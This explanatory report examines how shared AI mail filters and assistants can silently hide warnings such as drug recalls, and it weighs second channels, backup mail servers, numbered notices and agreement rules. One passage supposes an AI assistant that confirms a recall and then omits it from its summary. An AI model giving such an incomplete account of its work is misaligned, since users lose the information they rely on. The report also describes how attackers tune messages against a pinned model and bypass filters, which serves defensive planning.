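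On 2 December 2026, CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, thought AI companies were likely to meet the criteria for the list in future. He said they were interested in joining but gave no timetable.

Until then, DORA affects AI companies mainly through their customers. On 31 July 2026, the supervisors set out how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models). Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that this statement put no new legal duties on the models' suppliers. But financial firms must include terms on subcontracting in their technology contracts, with stricter requirements for services that support a critical or important function. A bank that buys a model directly would have the contract in its register. If the bank's mail provider uses the model,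 the bank may learn this through the subcontracting terms, especially if it has classified email as supporting a critical function.

Unlike CP-8, DORA can therefore cover the foundation model in principle. But the supervisors say they will assess whether critical suppliers have suitable risk management and governance. Nothing in their announcement suggests that they also plan to test whether two banks' mail filters discard the same message.

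Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, and about 29% began with failures at outside suppliers. But these reports will mostly leave out silent errors.

Neither set of rules covers an ordinary local newsroom, but the newsroom may still benefit. A mail provider that serves banks may already have prepared answers about its subcontractors, and the editors can ask for the same information.

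## What kind of second channel adds protection?

A second channel adds the most protection when it reaches the person by a different method, and switching brands often doesn't change the method. If the hospital's filter hides a recall, the pharmacist is more likely to learn of it from a colleague's phone call or by checking her quarantined mail than from a third AI assistant reading the same inbox. The ratings of seven options in the table are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have compared these options in a trial.

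| Second channel | Outage of the first channel | Silent error | Directed failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another brand on the same model | Helps if the model itself keeps running | Little help | Little help | A second account to check |
| Another brand on a different model | Helps if the host and cloud also differ | Some help, though many errors coincide | Some help, because an attacker must fool both models | A second account to check |
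| A pinned open-weight model run locally | Works on mail already downloaded | Some help, if it also reads quarantined mail | Guards against later changes to the model, not flaws already in it | Technical skill and upkeep |
| An unfiltered chronological view | No help if it shows the same mailbox | Strong for mail that software sorted or ranked away, none for mail rejected earlier | The same, unless the attacker controls the host | Time and exposure to phishing |
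| A search service with its own index | Helps | Helps if the user thinks to search | Some help, unless the attacker has influenced both services | Repeated searching |
| A backup mail exchanger run by another company | Helps if the main server stops accepting mail | No help | No help, and possibly a weaker way in | Two sets of filters to maintain |
| Telephone, post or meeting in person | Usually helps | Strong, if the other person has a separate source | Strong, because software at the mail provider can't intercept it | Staff time, and delay for post |

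### A second AI model

A second brand that uses the same model will often judge a message the same way as the first. A different model does better, but only if it can see the messages the first one removed. An assistant that reads only the inbox can't recover any of them. The earlier rough estimate from Kohli's models suggests that a different model with access to the quarantine would repeat about 40% of the filter's mistakes, so it could recover the other 60% of wrongly quarantined messages.

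The pharmacist's hospital could also run its own copy of an open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and pin it, or keep using the same version. No supplier can then switch it off or change it overnight. Test results also stay valid for longer. If a test took 300 days, like the one the newsroom considered, the results would still apply to the model in use at the end.

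However, pinning preserves any flaw already in the weights. It also gives an attacker a fixed target. If he knows which model the hospital uses, he can download it and rewrite a message until the model treats it as he wants, before sending the hospital anything. Phishing methods change, so a pinned filter will gradually get worse at recognising them. A pinned model is therefore more useful for finding genuine messages in the quarantine than for deciding alone which messages are safe.

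### Looking at everything

An unfiltered chronological view lists messages in order of arrival, without tabs, ranking or summaries. It exposes most of the silent errors an assistant can make after delivery. It can't show a message that a gateway rejected. To make those messages visible too, the hospital's administrator would have to quarantine doubtful mail instead of rejecting it, and let staff see the quarantine.

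This exposes people to a lot of dangerous mail. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first three months of 2026. Ordinary spam is a burden too. *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam* cites an estimate by the security company Symantec that spam made up 60% of the world's email in 2014. If that proportion applied to the pharmacist's mail today, she would have to sort through 60 spam messages a day to find 40 genuine ones.

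A safer version would list only the sender, subject and date of each quarantined message, with links and attachments disabled. She could skim the list in a minute or two and ask the administrator to release anything that mentions a drug she stocks. She could still miss a relevant message if its subject line were vague or she didn't recognise the sender.

### Search, telephone and meetings

A search service with its own index can find a page that another index lacks, but the pharmacist has to suspect a problem before she searches. She could search for her most important drugs every Monday, but it would be simpler to bookmark the regulator's recall list and open it directly. That avoids the search index, the ranking and the AI model, though she then depends on the regulator to list the recall and keep its website running.

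Telephone calls, letters and meetings avoid mail filters, but they can have hidden dependencies. A hospital's internet telephones may use the same broadband line as its email, and some mobile phones silence unknown callers. A messaging app may not be a safe substitute for a phone either, since Signal failed when AWS did.

A person can also pass on a machine's mistake. Suppose a colleague tells the pharmacist in person that a drug is safe, but he is relying on an assistant that found no recall. If her assistant uses the same model, his advice adds very little, so she should ask how he knows. To check a suspicious warning, she should call the manufacturer on a number she already has, because a forger can put his own number in the message.

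### Backup mail exchangers

A backup mail exchanger accepts a domain's mail when the main server doesn't respond. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (Ruohonen, 2020) examined about 2.1 million domains with mail exchangers in November 2019. About 60% used more than one mail server or server address, which can spread the load or provide a backup.

A domain's extra mail servers often belong to the same company. In the largest group of domains, which used several mail exchangers, more than half had Google or Microsoft as a host. Several servers at one company protect against the loss of one machine, but not against an error that affects the whole company.

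Some domains use different companies for their primary and backup mail servers. In August and September 2026, Park and colleagues found that the French classified-advertising site leboncoin.fr used Google's server first, with backups at the hosting company OVH. The streaming service hotstar.com used Google first and Proofpoint as a backup, while the software company Zendesk listed Mimecast before Google. Neither study counted how many domains do this.

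Even then, a backup helps only in some outages. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, for example, senders had no reason to try a backup if Exchange Online was still accepting and queuing mail. Many backups also only hold mail until the main host recovers, so staff need working mailboxes at the second company to read new mail during an outage.

The backup may also be less well protected. Park and colleagues found 417 domains whose main server supported encryption designed to resist future quantum computers while a backup did not. Someone who blocked access to the main server could push mail onto the weaker connection. In another 1,222 domains, only a backup supported this encryption. Spam filtering can differ between servers too. In an old discussion among New Zealand network operators, *Using nolisting to reduce spam*, one participant reported that spammers often tried the backup first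 because it usually had weaker spam protection and the main server trusted whatever it forwarded.

That is one operator's impression, but an experiment by Pagani and colleagues shows that spammers could use backup mail servers. They ran samples from four families of spam-sending malware against a domain whose main server never answered, and three of the families delivered spam through its working backup. The malware was active in 2014, so the results are poor evidence of how often spammers do this now.

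A related weakness appears when one company filters the mail and another stores it. Mail is supposed to go to the filter first, but an attacker can look for the mailbox host and connect to it directly. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unfiltered*, studied 673 .edu and 928 .com domains that used a separate filtering company and had mailboxes at Google, Microsoft or Zoho. They tested whether the hosts would reject mail that had not come through the filter, and found that an attacker could bypass it for 80% of the domains.

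This gap does not help a wrongly blocked recall notice get through, because the manufacturer's mail server follows the MX record. An administrator can close the gap by making the host accept mail only from the filter's servers. If the domain also has a backup, she must allow the backup's servers too, or the host will refuse mail the backup forwards.

Routing mail through another company can also interfere with the host's own checks. Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) describes forged messages that appear to come from the recipient's own organisation. They get through when mail goes through another server before reaching Microsoft 365 and the customer hasn't properly set up the connection and the rules against forgery. One such message failed the sender checks, but Microsoft's system took no action because of the complicated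 route. Microsoft has seen more of these attacks since May 2025. It says customers whose MX records point directly to its service are not vulnerable. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the message headers it published fit its explanation.

A hospital mainly worried about its mail server going down may still want a backup at another company, if someone keeps both sets of filters equally strict, but it shouldn't buy one to find missing recall notices.

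### How to make a missing message visible

Senders can also make hidden warnings easier to detect. The simplest method is to number the warnings. If the pharmacist receives the manufacturer's recall notices 41 and 43, she knows to ask for 42. The manufacturer has to send the same numbered series to everyone on the list, because a hospital that was sent only some of the notices would see gaps all the time. The pharmacist or her software also has to check the numbers.

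Numbering can't show that the latest message is missing until the next one arrives, and the latest message is the one most likely to matter. If the manufacturer sends a notice every two months, she won't discover that notice 42 is missing until 43 arrives two months later. If a filter blocks everything from that sender, she will never see a gap in the numbers.

With acknowledgements, the sender checks whether each notice was seen. The manufacturer asks every hospital to confirm that it has seen the recall notice and telephones those that don't reply. This works even if the pharmacist doesn't know she is missing anything, but it can require many calls. Suppose the manufacturer writes to 5,000 hospitals, 50 never see the notice, and 10% of the rest forget to reply. The manufacturer then has to call about 545 hospitals to find the 50 that missed the notice.

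The hospital should confirm the recall notice by another route, such as a phone call or a form on a website it already knows, because a fault that affects its incoming mail may also affect its replies. Automatic confirmations are also risky. Security software may open a confirmation link before any person sees it, and an assistant that answers routine mail might confirm a recall and then leave it out of the summary. Asking for the affected batch number would prevent confirmation by an accidental click, but not by an assistant that can read the notice, so for a serious recall the manufacturer should speak to a person.

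Recalls don't follow a schedule, but the manufacturer can send a message every Friday that says "no new recalls". If Friday's message doesn't arrive, the pharmacist calls. In CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), six government agencies similarly advise companies dealing with an outage to publish regular, timestamped updates, even when there is no news.

Combining the schedule with numbering also helps when a filter blocks only the recall and lets the routine messages through. If each Friday message gives the number of the latest recall notice, a pharmacist who received notice 41 but not 42 will find the gap within a week. An attacker could hide the recall only by blocking the Friday message, which she would notice, or by altering the number. She can guard against alteration by getting the number from a recorded telephone line instead of her assistant's summary.

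Even a reliable schedule produces false alarms. If she gets a weekly message from each of 20 suppliers and 1% go missing, she will have about ten false alarms a year. That is manageable if a call to check takes five minutes and somebody answers. It would be much harder for a local newsroom with hundreds of sources, most of whom would never agree to send weekly messages.

### Waiting for two channels to agree

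Every extra channel that can deliver a warning can also deliver a false one. Suppose that three independent channels each pass a given false message, such as a forged recall, 2% of the time. The chance that at least one passes it is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

The pharmacist could decide to act only when at least two channels carry the same message. There are three ways for exactly two channels to pass a false message, and one way for all three to pass it, so the chance of a false alarm becomes

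3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

This is about 50 times lower, but a true warning must now arrive twice. If each channel loses one true warning in ten, all three lose it only 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least two lose it, so that she doesn't act, is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The table shows how the results change if two of the three channels share a filter that makes every decision for both.

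| Channels | She acts when | False message acted on | True warning missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It carries the message | 2% | 10% |
| Three independent | Any one carries it | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Three independent | At least two carry it | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| Three, two of them sharing a filter | Any one carries it | 4.0% | 1% |
| Three, two of them sharing a filter | At least two carry it | 2% | 10% |

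In the last row, she does no better than with a single channel, because the independent channel, the most valuable of the three, has no effect on the result. If the shared filter passes a message, two channels agree and she acts. If the filter blocks it, at most one channel carries it and she does nothing.

Even if only one in ten of each channel's mistakes with false messages comes from a cause common to all three (β = 0.1), the false-alarm rate under the agreement rule still rises from 0.12% to about 0.30%.

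The calculation also assumes that a forger doesn't adapt his message to get past all three channels. Forgers can send the same message very widely. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. If a forged recall arrives in both of the pharmacist's mailboxes, she has two copies of one claim. Two matching messages are stronger evidence if they come from people who learned of the recall separately.

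She can use different rules for different decisions. One credible message is enough reason to set the batch aside and call the manufacturer, while destroying the stock can wait for confirmation. If forgers tried 100 false recalls on her in a year, the any-one rule would lead to about six unnecessary calls, which is a small burden for cutting missed warnings from 2.8% to 0.1%. A busy newsroom that receives thousands of false tips could not check them all so thoroughly, and might sensibly require agreement for minor stories but not for threats to public safety.

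### What official advice says

*Communicating Under Pressure*, published on 2 September 2026, is a guide for service providers on keeping customers and staff informed during outages. CISA wrote it with the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise providers to set up backup methods and test them regularly. Their examples are backup email and messaging, text messages, phone trees (in which each person calls several others), radios, conference lines and out-of-band communication (a route separate from the affected system).

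The advice does not mention shared AI models or tell providers to check whether the backup shares suppliers with the main system, so a provider could follow it by using two email services behind one filter. A phone tree or a radio would bypass that filter, although the agencies don't discuss this reason for using them. The agencies also expect people to switch when the main system is "degraded or compromised", so their advice has the same weakness against silent errors as a PACE plan.

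CISA (2026) also announced joint guidance in July on how operators of critical infrastructure can prepare to isolate vital systems during a crisis and keep essential operations running. Drills can expose weak plans. A consultant writes in Security Magazine that he starts exercises by taking away his clients' email and Teams, and that most organisations then "completely fall apart". He sells such exercises, so he may be biased, but a drill is a cheap way for a hospital to find out whether it has the same problem.

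### What people will keep doing

Any method that depends on each person's effort will lose users. Park and colleagues cite a study of email encryption at one university, where 5.46% of users had ever used either of the two main encryption systems and only 0.06% of emails were encrypted. Encryption tools are harder to use than a quarantine list, but checking the list every day also means spending time on a danger people rarely see. Most days the pharmacist will find nothing, and on a busy ward she will soon skip the check.

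For people who aren't confident with technology, an unfiltered view may do more harm than good, because they are more likely to open a dangerous message than to find a missing warning. A phone call from someone they know is probably a better second channel.

Organisations can take over some of this work from individuals. A hospital could have one trained person check the whole pharmacy's quarantine each morning, and use software to detect missing numbers and late weekly messages. That person needs a deputy, or the check will stop whenever she goes on holiday.
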